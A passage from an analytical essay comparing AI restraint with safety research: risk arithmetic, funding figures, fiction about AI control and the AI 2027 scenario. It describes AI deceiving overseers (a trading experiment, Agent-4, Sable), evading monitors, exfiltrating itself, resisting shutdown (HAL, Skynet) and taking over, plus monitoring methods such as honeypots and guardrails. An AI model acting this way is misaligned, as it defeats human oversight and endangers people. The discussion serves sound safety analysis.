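| Case | Chance of building | Danger | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Restraint makes building less likely | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Research makes the system safer | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.162 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.144 |
| A partial ban leaves building to careless developers | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

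In this example, restraint cuts its number by ten percentage points, or a ninth, and research cuts its number by only two points, or a tenth. They do almost equally well because the effect depends on the proportional cut. Choosing between them therefore requires an estimate of which cut is easier to achieve.

A partial ban can do harm by leaving the work to less careful rivals. In this example, it is worse than no ban if the danger from those rivals exceeds 0.18 / 0.8, or 22.5%, which is an eighth higher than the danger from the original developers.

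Restraint and safety research each reduce risk most when the other fails. The research in the table lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1.8 percentage points if dangerous AI is 90% likely to be built, but by only 0.2 points if a ban has cut that likelihood to 10%. So people who expect every ban to fail have more reason to work on alignment, and people who think alignment is hopeless have more reason to campaign for a ban.

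The formula leaves out time. Only a lasting ban substantially lowers the chance that somebody eventually builds superintelligence, but a temporary pause can still lower the danger by giving researchers longer to prepare. The formula also assumes a single launch. If ten companies each launched a superintelligence with an independent 2% danger, the total risk would be about 18%. Finally, the formula covers only catastrophe, so it omits the benefits of AI and the concentration of power that a ban might cause.

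Amodei objects to thinking of AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. That is a good objection to treating the 20% as fixed, but the formula doesn't require it to be.

### What extra time buys

Amodei hopes that pacing will gain "an extra year or two". According to The Indian Express, he wants AI companies to use that time to run their operations better, improve alignment and interpretability, and test their models for longer. He also wants the public to have time to debate how people should use AI.

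Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

He somewhat understates what researchers could have learned in 2023. That November, researchers at Apollo reported an experiment in which GPT-4 played a stock trader, acted on an illegal inside tip and then hid the reason from its manager. Governments could also have spent a pause training inspectors and learning to track chips, neither of which requires a capable model. But he is right that today's models have many more faults to study.

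If time is worth more when models are more capable, there is a case for following Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later. Grace has heard a more cautious version, which is to get as close as possible to dangerous AI and then stop. Developers would have to recognize when they are close, and stop just when the product is most valuable. The margin could also be very small. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet.

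The Indian Express reports that he wants to restrict China's access to chips and widen the American lead over the next three to five years, which could make it easier to negotiate limits later. If the swarm he fears arrives when he expects, it will come years before those negotiations.

Faster progress also gives safety researchers less time to study each advance. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If an advance that used to take twelve months now takes six, researchers can do only half as much work on it, unless AI speeds up their work equally. A rule that halved the pace would only give them as much time per advance as they had a year earlier.

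A delay in building dangerous AI does not guarantee that anyone will use the time for safety research, since a company's engineers could spend it improving their training methods instead.

### What research contributes to restraint

Without safety research, a pause could end only when people gave up on it or stopped worrying. Research offers a better way to end it. The Statement on Superintelligence requires scientific consensus on safety, and the law Amodei proposes would set safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Safety researchers have to work out what to measure, and how to measure it in a model whose behavior may be aimed at passing the test.

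Evaluators embedded in AI companies also depend on technical research, because they can confirm that a company is holding back only if they have reliable tests of what its models can do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors, offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival AI companies. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes these inspections as aimed at risks such as models escaping before release.

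Evidence of danger can also persuade people who would otherwise oppose restraint. Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, was skeptical about slowing down in 2023 but now advocates it. He gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He cites METR's investigation of the attack, so safety research helped change his mind. The mirror-life biologists also changed their minds when they analyzed the risks of their own project.

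Publishing such evidence can also help other developers speed up. Anthropic removed many details from METR's report about the company's speed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that explaining what caused the acceleration could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, and accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He also said the details were commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy was for safety.

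### Safety research that speeds up AI

The longest-running dispute about how restraint and safety research affect each other concerns training from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published in 2017 by Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues, addressed the safety problem that people often can't write down exactly what they want a system to do. People compared pairs of short video clips of a system's behavior. A second model learned to predict which clip they would prefer, and the system then trained to earn high scores from that model. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

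The method was also very valuable commercially. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, whose success that winter drew money and competitors into the field. Critics concluded that alignment researchers had helped start the race they had feared.

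Christiano replied in January 2023 that simpler methods would have made chatbots nearly as useful, and that researchers needed a basic method before they could study harder problems. He added that holding the method back would have hidden how capable models already were and made later progress more sudden. This is plausible, since companies had strong reasons to make their models more helpful. But nobody can test what would have happened without the method, and even a few months' delay might have been useful.

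A variation on the example shows when such a method does more harm than good. Suppose it removes a tenth of the danger but also brings superintelligence forward by a year, and other researchers would have removed a tenth of the danger in that year. The gain and the loss cancel. If the method brings superintelligence forward by only a month, it is clearly worth having. If it removes only a hundredth of the danger and brings superintelligence forward by a year, its inventors should not have developed it.

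Better alignment can also make misuse easier. A model that reliably does what its user wants is more useful to a terrorist than an unreliable one, unless its developers have trained it to refuse harmful requests. People can often remove this refusal training from a published model at little cost.

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the rule of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Moving people and money from riskier to safer AI work, which Grace counts as a form of slowing down, follows this rule. The rule favors tools that detect deception over training methods that make a chatbot more pleasant to use, although a single technique can do both.

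Progress in safety is hard to distinguish from progress in general. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability and training compute. A company could therefore report a safety improvement when it had only trained a bigger model. The improvement may still be real, since a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but safety researchers don't need to work on improvements that general progress will bring anyway. They are more useful on problems that remain, or get worse, as models become more capable.

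### False assurance

Safety work can also persuade people that a system is safer than it is. If testers find nothing wrong, the model may be safe or the test may be poor, and a politician usually can't tell which. Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report can be incomplete.

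Making the reports compulsory may not help much. thezvi argues that companies could easily write them to satisfy the letter of the law. He says Anthropic already has one safety document for SB 53, a California law, and a separate one that it takes more seriously.

Safety research can make a system safer and still raise the overall chance of catastrophe if people overestimate how much it helped. Suppose worried governments would have imposed restrictions that cut the chance of superintelligence being built from 90% to 60%. If superintelligence, once built, has a 20% chance of causing catastrophe, the overall chance is 12%. Now suppose research lowers the 20% to 18%, and governments are so reassured that they drop their restrictions. The chance of superintelligence being built returns to 90%, and the overall chance of catastrophe rises to 16.2%.

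This is a reason to have independent researchers check safety claims, not to do less research. Testing also reveals problems, such as OpenAI's own finding that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors. Without that testing, officials would have had less reason to worry.

Weak restraint can also give false assurance. Common Dreams quotes safety experts who think Amodei's proposals would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. If Congress passed them and considered the matter settled, a stronger law might be harder to pass.

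### Doing research during a halt

Some researchers say they need frontier models because the faults that worry them most, such as skilled deception, appear only in very capable systems. A halt would stop the supply of new frontier models. Amodei's comparison with bacteria supports this worry, because if the models of 2023 were too simple for anyone to learn about today's models from them, the same may be true of today's models and superintelligence.

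His comparison with a gold mine supports the opposite view, because researchers could still study every existing model during a halt. By his account, those models would keep them busy for years.

Most of their experiments would probably be allowed even under a strict halt. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI agents looked for ways to fix known faults, and each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on a single processor. If that processor was an H100, each attempt took about 2 × 10^18 operations, and all 1,601 attempts together took about 3 × 10^21. That total is less than a third of what the MIRI draft treaty would allow without permission. The AI agents could also continue working, since the draft would keep existing models in use.

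The draft's limits on research could cause more trouble than its limits on compute. It restricts work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable, and an inspector in 2022 might reasonably have included training from human feedback. Officials would have to separate safety research from capabilities research, and Anthropic has the same problem with the safety exemption in its waiting period.

If frontier development stopped, researchers also couldn't check whether a safety method that works on today's models works on a stronger one. At some point they would have to train a stronger model to find out. Governments could permit these training runs one at a time, much as they could end a pause in stages, which would give researchers longer to study each model than they have now.

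### Building a safer kind of AI

Developers might have a third option besides building a dangerous superintelligence or building none. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building AI as a tool like Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driving to a person. A tool has no plans of its own to protect, so it should have no reason to resist correction.

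Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave a more detailed proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025). Their Scientist AI would have two parts, one that generates theories to explain observations and one that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would attach probabilities to their conclusions to avoid overconfidence. Developers would train the system to explain the world, not to please people or pursue goals.

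Scientist AI could help researchers choose experiments, including AI safety experiments. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action when that chance is too high. The threshold would have to be very strict. If agents take a million actions a day and the guardrail allows any with less than a one-in-a-million chance of harm, up to one harmful action a day could still get through on average.

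The main objection to building tool AIs instead of agents is that agents are more useful. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that tools are slower than agents because a person has to approve every step. He also thought agents would become more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns faster. The market has mostly developed as he expected, and AI companies now compete to sell agents that write and run software on their own.

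A safe design lowers the overall risk only to the extent that it replaces dangerous ones. Suppose agents carry a 20% risk and Scientist AI carries a 2% risk. If Scientist AI replaces agents half the time, the average risk falls to 11%. If it replaces them only 10% of the time, the average is still about 18%. Scientist AI would therefore probably need to be combined with restraint, such as a law against agents above a certain level of capability.

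Such a law would be hard to write, because a short program could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the action that would best achieve some goal and carrying out each answer. Companies have less reason to oppose the guardrail, because they can add one to their agents and still sell them. But the guardrail would have to understand the plans of an agent that might be more capable than it is.

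### People and money

Very few people work on either strategy. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on LessWrong, estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. A commenter pointed out that the author kept revising past figures upward and suggested that the true number could be 50% to 100% higher. Even double the estimate, 1,200 technical researchers, would be few compared with the roughly 5,000 researchers at leading AI companies or the 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences.

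Funding for AI safety is growing much faster than staff. The table shows estimates by Manifund, one of the smaller funders, of what donors gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
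| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

These add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, though Manifund counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. The totals also leave out what AI companies and most governments spend. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leads a £27 million fund for alignment research that has made its first 60 grants.

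The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has grown especially fast. It says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and training people for the field. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

The sums are still small compared with spending on AI. Alibaba alone has announced more than $53 billion of investment, nearly 30 times what all these donors expect to give in 2026. The donors' total is about 0.6% of the $310 billion a year that Jones's lower figure implies for the United States.

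But donors may now have trouble finding enough people to pay. In the 2025 count, technical staff were growing by 21% a year and other staff by about 30%. If that continued into 2026, the money available per person would have risen from about $500,000 to $1.3 million. These per-person figures are rough, because companies pay many of these people and some grants cover several years. Funders are trying to train more researchers. Kairos, which brings new people into the field, has received $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years and doubled in size in six months.

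Nobody seems to have counted the people or money behind restraint alone. The 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy include many who want ordinary regulation rather than a halt, so there are probably far fewer campaigners for a halt than technical researchers. The campaigners could use new money faster, though, because advertising and lobbying firms already exist, while a good alignment researcher takes years to train.

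Where the money comes from also affects who gets it. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it has little reason to pay for a campaign to stop the company's main work. Coefficient Giving donates its shares in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity to keep its policy funding independent of those companies. Tallinn openly favors restriction, and his priorities include speed limits and off-switches. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from July, found that all the big donors except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. A few people's opinions may therefore decide how much support each strategy gets.

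A field may be small because progress there is difficult, so the next dollar won't always do the most good there. If Congress would reject a ban whatever anyone did, more campaigners wouldn't lower the chance of building superintelligence. If alignment needs one discovery that nobody knows how to look for, a thousand more researchers might not lower the danger much. Funding work that helps both strategies is safer, such as independent testing of models and better ways to verify what chips are doing. Barnett and colleagues graded 35 measures for a halt and found that 20 still need significant work or lack a prototype, so plenty of that work remains.

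## How fiction and forecast scenarios depict the control of AI

Novelists and filmmakers imagined both strategies long before anyone drafted an AI treaty or ran an alignment experiment. In most of the well-known stories, people build a thinking machine and fail to control it, though in a few they refuse to build one. Forecasters have since written scenarios that read like stories but give dates and state their assumptions.

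### Rules that misfire

Isaac Asimov's robots, which he began writing about around 1940, have three laws built into their brains. A robot must not harm a person or allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the first two laws. These laws are a technical safety method, and most of the stories are about how they go wrong.

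In "Runaround" (1942), two engineers on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. Because the robot was expensive, its makers gave it an unusually strong drive to protect itself, and there is danger near the pool. The weak order and the strong drive cancel out at a certain distance from the pool, where the robot runs in circles, like the boat in the racing game. One engineer breaks the deadlock by walking into danger, which makes the law about protecting people override the other two.

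"Little Lost Robot" (1947) is closer to deceptive alignment. A research station weakens the law about protecting people in some of its robots, because the robots keep interrupting work that is only slightly dangerous. After an angry physicist tells one of the altered robots to get lost, it hides among dozens of ordinary robots that look the same and copies their behavior in test after test.

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and kills all but one of the crew. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, this happens because HAL's makers designed it to report information accurately, but officials ordered it to hide the mission's purpose from the two astronauts who were awake. The conflict makes HAL unreliable, and it attacks the astronauts when they threaten to disconnect it.

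The engineers in Asimov's robot stories know which laws each robot has and only need to work out what those laws imply. Today's AI companies lack that advantage, because they can train a model on a list of rules but can't check whether the model has adopted them.

### Machines that overrule their keepers

In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody, including the government itself, can get in to tamper with it. Colossus finds a Soviet counterpart and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. Technicians then try to disable the warheads in secret, but Colossus notices.

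Longreads (2015) points out that *WarGames* explored a similar theme 13 years later. In the film, the military gives a computer control of the missiles because too many human crews failed to launch during a drill. The computer nearly starts a war, and stops only after simulating enough wars to conclude that nobody can win.

In *The Terminator* (1984), a defense network called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate people. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet attacked when its frightened operators tried to switch it off. In *Ex Machina* (2015), an inventor locks a humanlike robot called Ava in a remote house and invites a programmer to test it. The inventor secretly wants to know whether Ava can manipulate the visitor into helping it escape. Ava succeeds, and the inventor dies as a result. Anyone who tests a real system for dangerous abilities faces a milder version of this problem, since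 the test is safe only if the containment holds against a system that has those abilities.

### Makers and societies that stop

doc.surf's *Artificial intelligence in fiction* credits Asimov with the term "Frankenstein complex" for stories in which a robot turns on its creator. In Mary Shelley's novel (1818), Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature and abandons it in disgust. Readers who think he should never have made it will take the novel as a warning in favor of restraint. Those who blame him for abandoning it may conclude that he needed to take better care of what he made.

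Frankenstein does practice restraint later in the book, but only after his first creature is out of his control. The creature asks for a companion, and Frankenstein starts making one but destroys it half-finished because he fears the pair's descendants would threaten humanity. The creature takes revenge by killing Frankenstein's best friend and bride.

In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a professor persuades the people of a country that machines are evolving and will eventually replace them, so they destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. They chose that cutoff after years of arguing about whether a kind of mangle used by washerwomen was dangerous. Butler was partly joking, but legislators who want to ban superintelligence have the same trouble deciding which systems to include.

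Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place more than ten thousand years after a revolt against computers and robots. A religious commandment still forbids anyone to make a machine in the likeness of a human mind. People called Mentats train to do the calculations that computers once did. An emperor and a powerful religion enforce the ban, an arrangement that would concern people who worry about concentrated power.

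In the *Terminator* films, restraint seems to prevent a war with AI but only postpones it. In the 1991 film, the heroes persuade the engineer whose research would lead to Skynet to destroy his work. In the 2003 film, the war turns out to be inevitable, a plot choice that also served the studio's commercial interest in continuing the series.

### What the stories have in common

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and finds four hopes about AI, each with a matching fear.

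| What people hope for | What they fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing their identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| Machines that fulfill their desires | Becoming redundant to one another |
| Power over others | Machines turning against them |

Each hope turns into its corresponding fear when people lose control of the machine. The government in *Colossus*, for example, has power over its enemies for as long as it controls the computer. Dihal explains in a lecture that imagined machines so often escape because the humanlike qualities they need to do what people hope for also allow them to refuse. That is a good account of Ava, but real systems can do the wrong thing without being humanlike or refusing anything, as the boat in the racing game did.

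The pattern may also be partly cultural. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) describes the framework as one for English-language Western stories, so it may not fit Chinese or Japanese stories.

### What plots leave out

The stories contain very little ordinary safety research. A team that spends six years making a monitoring tool slightly more reliable would be a poor subject for a film, as would the AI agents that tried one fix after another in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

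It is even harder to write a plot about a machine that nobody builds. Butler and Herbert put the decision not to build such machines in the distant past and write mainly about other things. If a committee considers a dangerous project and rejects it, there is no story, although this may be the best possible outcome.

Writers also prefer disasters that people can fight. In an essay discussed below, Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that films rarely show humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning. Sudden extinction may be more likely than a war in which heroes defeat robots, but it would be less fun to watch.

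We can't learn from famous stories how often people lose control of machines, because a story about control usually needs a failure. Such stories tend to leave out the cases where people kept control, just as a list of plane crashes leaves out the flights that landed safely.

### *AI 2027*

A forecast scenario is an attempt to describe what could actually happen. The best-known one about superintelligence is *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. Its main authors were Daniel Kokotajlo (formerly of OpenAI), Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and got feedback from over 100 people.

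The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which uses its models to speed up AI research. China steals one of the models in February 2027. By March an AI can do all the company's coding, and by September a model called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking roughly 50 times as fast as a person, and the staff can barely follow what the copies do.

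OpenBrain tries to keep control by having older models monitor newer ones and by setting up honeypots, which are situations where a model could misbehave, apparently unobserved. The results for Agent-4's predecessor are inconclusive, because it might have adopted the company's rules or might be behaving well only until a better opportunity arises. Agent-4's goals turn out to be continuing its research and gaining influence, with almost no regard for people. American diplomats briefly consider a treaty to restrain AI development, but the government prefers to widen its lead, and Chinese overtures produce no agreement.

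In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland says that the company next notices signs that its AIs are sabotaging alignment research, and an employee quits and leaks a memo about them. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down.

In the race ending, OpenBrain continues, and the AIs design successors that share their goals. People gradually hand over the company, the government and a growing robot economy to the AIs. The American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal that serves them but not the people who sign it. In 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI. It aligns its system but never has enough time to be sure it has succeeded.

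In both endings of *AI 2027*, the company builds superintelligence, so even the slowdown ending only slows development. That ending also depends on luck. Lifland says the team tried for some time to write a good ending that would still work if alignment took longer than a few months, but couldn't make the international politics realistic. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review hosted by MIRI, calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown.

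### Dates and assumptions

Unlike a novel, *AI 2027* states where it could be wrong. It describes its forecast as much less reliable after 2026, and says the step from AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to AI that beats people at everything could happen up to five times slower or faster than depicted. The scenario uses 2027 because it seemed the most likely single year, but the median estimates behind it were somewhat later.

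In the scenario "AI 2027", models stop reasoning in English and start using streams of numbers that people can't read. "AI 2027" says that if models still reasoned mostly in honest English when they began to automate AI research, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic. OpenAI has since used a limited form of unreadable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, so this shift away from English looks more plausible than it did in 2025.

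A single plot makes one future much more vivid than the rest. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) instead presents five scenarios, including some in which AI stops improving much. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) compares several futures on the same six scales, such as capability, security and cooperation. This makes the differences between them easy to see, though the comparison is probably less gripping than a story.

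### How the predictions did

In February 2026 the team graded its own forecasts for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measures with numbers ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions were on pace. Some examples:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
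| Leading company's annualized revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% is an average by category. The team preferred this method because seven of the 15 predictions with numbers were about computing power, which would otherwise dominate. If every prediction counts equally, the average is 75%.

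If progress continued at 65% of the predicted speed, the transition from AI automating all coding to superintelligence would take longer than the predicted year and fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before, which moves the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The team deserves credit for making predictions specific enough to be proved wrong, though some were easy or vague. It admits that one long passage about how companies train models was already true when it published the scenario. A commenter complained that the team also predicted companies would update their models "frequently" but didn't say how often.

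The grades also mostly cover predictions about capability, money and products. They give some support to the forecast of rapid progress, but very little to the claim that a model will turn against its makers, because the scenario doesn't have that happening until late 2027.

### The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that superintelligence would kill everyone, and they include a story about an AI takeover. In the story, a company called Galvanic leaves its new AI, Sable, running overnight on an enormous number of chips to work on famous math problems. Sable reasons in a form its developers can't read and realizes that it wants things they would not allow. It hides this, gets a copy of itself out of the company, and acquires money and human helpers. Later it releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. People hand over more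 and more computing power because they need AI to find treatments, and eventually everyone dies.

The story illustrates the view that it is easy to predict who would win a conflict between people and a superintelligence but hard to predict how, much as a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat him. Its details are not meant as predictions. This view is reasonable if the AI is that much stronger, but the story can't show that it would be.

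They also reject the old story of the genie who grants its owner's wishes. In *Aligned to whom?*, on the book's website, they call superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp", and warn that treating it as a prize would encourage countries to race. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is closer to the genie story. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

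### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complained that more than half of the people to whom he mentioned advanced AI immediately brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov. They treated the films as if the events had happened somewhere, perhaps on another planet, and might happen again, though few believed the films were prophecies. He had first used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to the LessWrong page of that name.

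Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had argued that connecting computers to the brain wouldn't make people much smarter, because an advanced traveler in a Vernor Vinge novel didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the traveler had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

One of Yudkowsky's objections is that an author can't write "I don't know". An honest forecast spreads its confidence over many possibilities, while a story has to choose one and specify even its small details. Asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, means picking one possibility before looking for any reason to pick it. Yudkowsky loosely puts the number of possibilities at 100 bits, or about 10^30. Most of the work of forecasting is narrowing these down to a few worth discussing, and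 starting from the film skips this work. He thinks the worst damage is that people who rely on other authors' imaginations stop using their own.

### Why detail is misleading

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The chance of the whole story is 0.8^10, or about 11%. An eleventh step at 80% would lower it to about 9%.

Many people, though, would find the longer story more likely. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. At a forecasting conference, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked one group to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher figure, although its scenario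 was only one of the ways relations could break off and so couldn't be more likely. The invasion provided a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

Lifland accepts that extra detail makes a scenario less likely. He told AXRP that the particular goals his team gave the AIs in its scenario had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

A scenario that leaves out everything improbable can be too uneventful to be realistic. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that some extraordinary event happens. A writer who chose the most likely outcome every month would never include one, but the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%.

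### Many paths to one outcome

A common reply is that the details don't matter because many paths lead to the same outcome. Lifland thinks that once misaligned AIs run everything, the outcome no longer depends on whether they use a biological weapon or something else. Suppose each of the ten steps could happen in two independent ways, each with an 80% chance. Each step then has a 96% chance of happening, and the chance that all ten happen is about 66%.

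Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also produce estimates that are much too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2%. Trump won the nomination, though one result can't prove the estimate wrong. But whatever got him through one stage probably helped him through the next, so a forecaster should have raised the later figures. The same could be true of AI, since a model that has already deceived its developers and escaped is probably capable enough to do what comes next.

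But there are also many paths to a good outcome. Developers might notice the deception early, a rival government might detect the project, or the model might have no interest in power. People can write many stories of either kind, so to learn which are more likely, we need evidence from outside the stories, such as experiments on deception or records of what governments have agreed to.

### *The Terminator* proves nothing either way

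People also dismiss a danger by saying that it sounds like a film. In *AI 2027*, officials underestimate AI partly because superintelligence "sounds like science fiction".

Dismissing an argument about AI danger because it resembles *The Terminator* is as mistaken as believing it for that reason. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Hollywood would probably have made the film whether or not AI was going to be dangerous, so the resemblance isn't evidence either way. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, and real ones were used in 1945, but time machines have appeared in many more novels and nobody has built one.

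### What a story can do

A story can show that an outcome is coherent. For example, a believable account of a computer that hires people over the internet is a good answer to the claim that a computer without a body could never harm anyone. It shows that the claim needs a better argument, though not that the harm is likely.

Writing a story can also expose a missing step in a plan. A policy writer can simply say that the government would shut the AI down, but a novelist has to decide who does it, how they know they should, and what the AI is doing in the meantime. A thriller about the MIRI draft treaty would soon come to the scene in which the United States suspects there is a secret Chinese data center and China vetoes the inspection.

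Lifland and his colleagues tried to write a robust slowdown into their scenario but failed. OpenBrain had only a few months to spare because China was close behind, so a longer delay needed China's cooperation. Their failure doesn't prove that such a delay is impossible, since it may partly reflect a lack of imagination.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a follow-up to *AI 2027*. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it depicts the United States and China making a verified deal to ban runaway self-improvement, with superintelligence arriving in 2040 after a decade of alignment work. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that companies in several countries would develop AI slowly under the deal. Unlike *AI 2027*, the new scenario is a recommendation. Semafor describes the group behind it as advocating a temporary pause in frontier research, and quotes Kokotajlo as saying "We're not exactly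 de-growthers". The scenario's longer delay depends on the two governments signing the deal and being able to verify compliance.

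## How stories affect public opinion and politicians

People who watch a lot of science fiction are more likely than others to oppose weapons that choose their own targets. The films may have made them wary, or people who already distrust machines may enjoy such films more. Researchers can't separate these explanations with a survey alone, but they can with an experiment in which they show a story to people picked at random and compare them with people who haven't seen it. They have run few such experiments about AI, and most used short texts instead of films.

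### Films and killer robots

In *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* (2018), the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction affects opinions about autonomous weapons. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and checked whether opinions changed when the questions called the weapons "killer robots". Half the sample said which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, before answering the questions about weapons, and the other half did so afterwards. If films shape opinion, people who had just been reminded of them might be more hostile to the weapons.

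Young and Carpenter reported on the politics site Good Authority that neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more than others did, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. The link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons is only a correlation, but the effect of the reminder is better evidence that films influence their fans. A list of film titles is a much weaker stimulus than watching a film, so the experiment may have missed an effect on everyone else.

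Few of the Americans mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words. In the survey for *Scary Robots*, 622 British people described AI as they would to a friend, and only 14 mentioned fiction, two of whom named *The Terminator*. However, a quarter of the descriptions mentioned robots, so films may have shaped how people picture AI even if they didn't mention them.

The full British sample of 1,078 people also reacted to the four hopes and four fears described earlier. Of these people, 44% had heard the idea that computers might become more powerful than people, and 45% found it worrying. More people, 51%, were worried by the idea that people might come to prefer AI's company to each other's. Only 20% had heard that idea before, so people can evidently find an idea alarming without having met it in a film.

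About 62% felt unable to influence how AI develops, and some said that technology would advance whatever anyone did. This belief could limit support for restraint more than a lack of fear does, since people have little reason to campaign against something they think can't be stopped.

### Headlines, articles and a book talk

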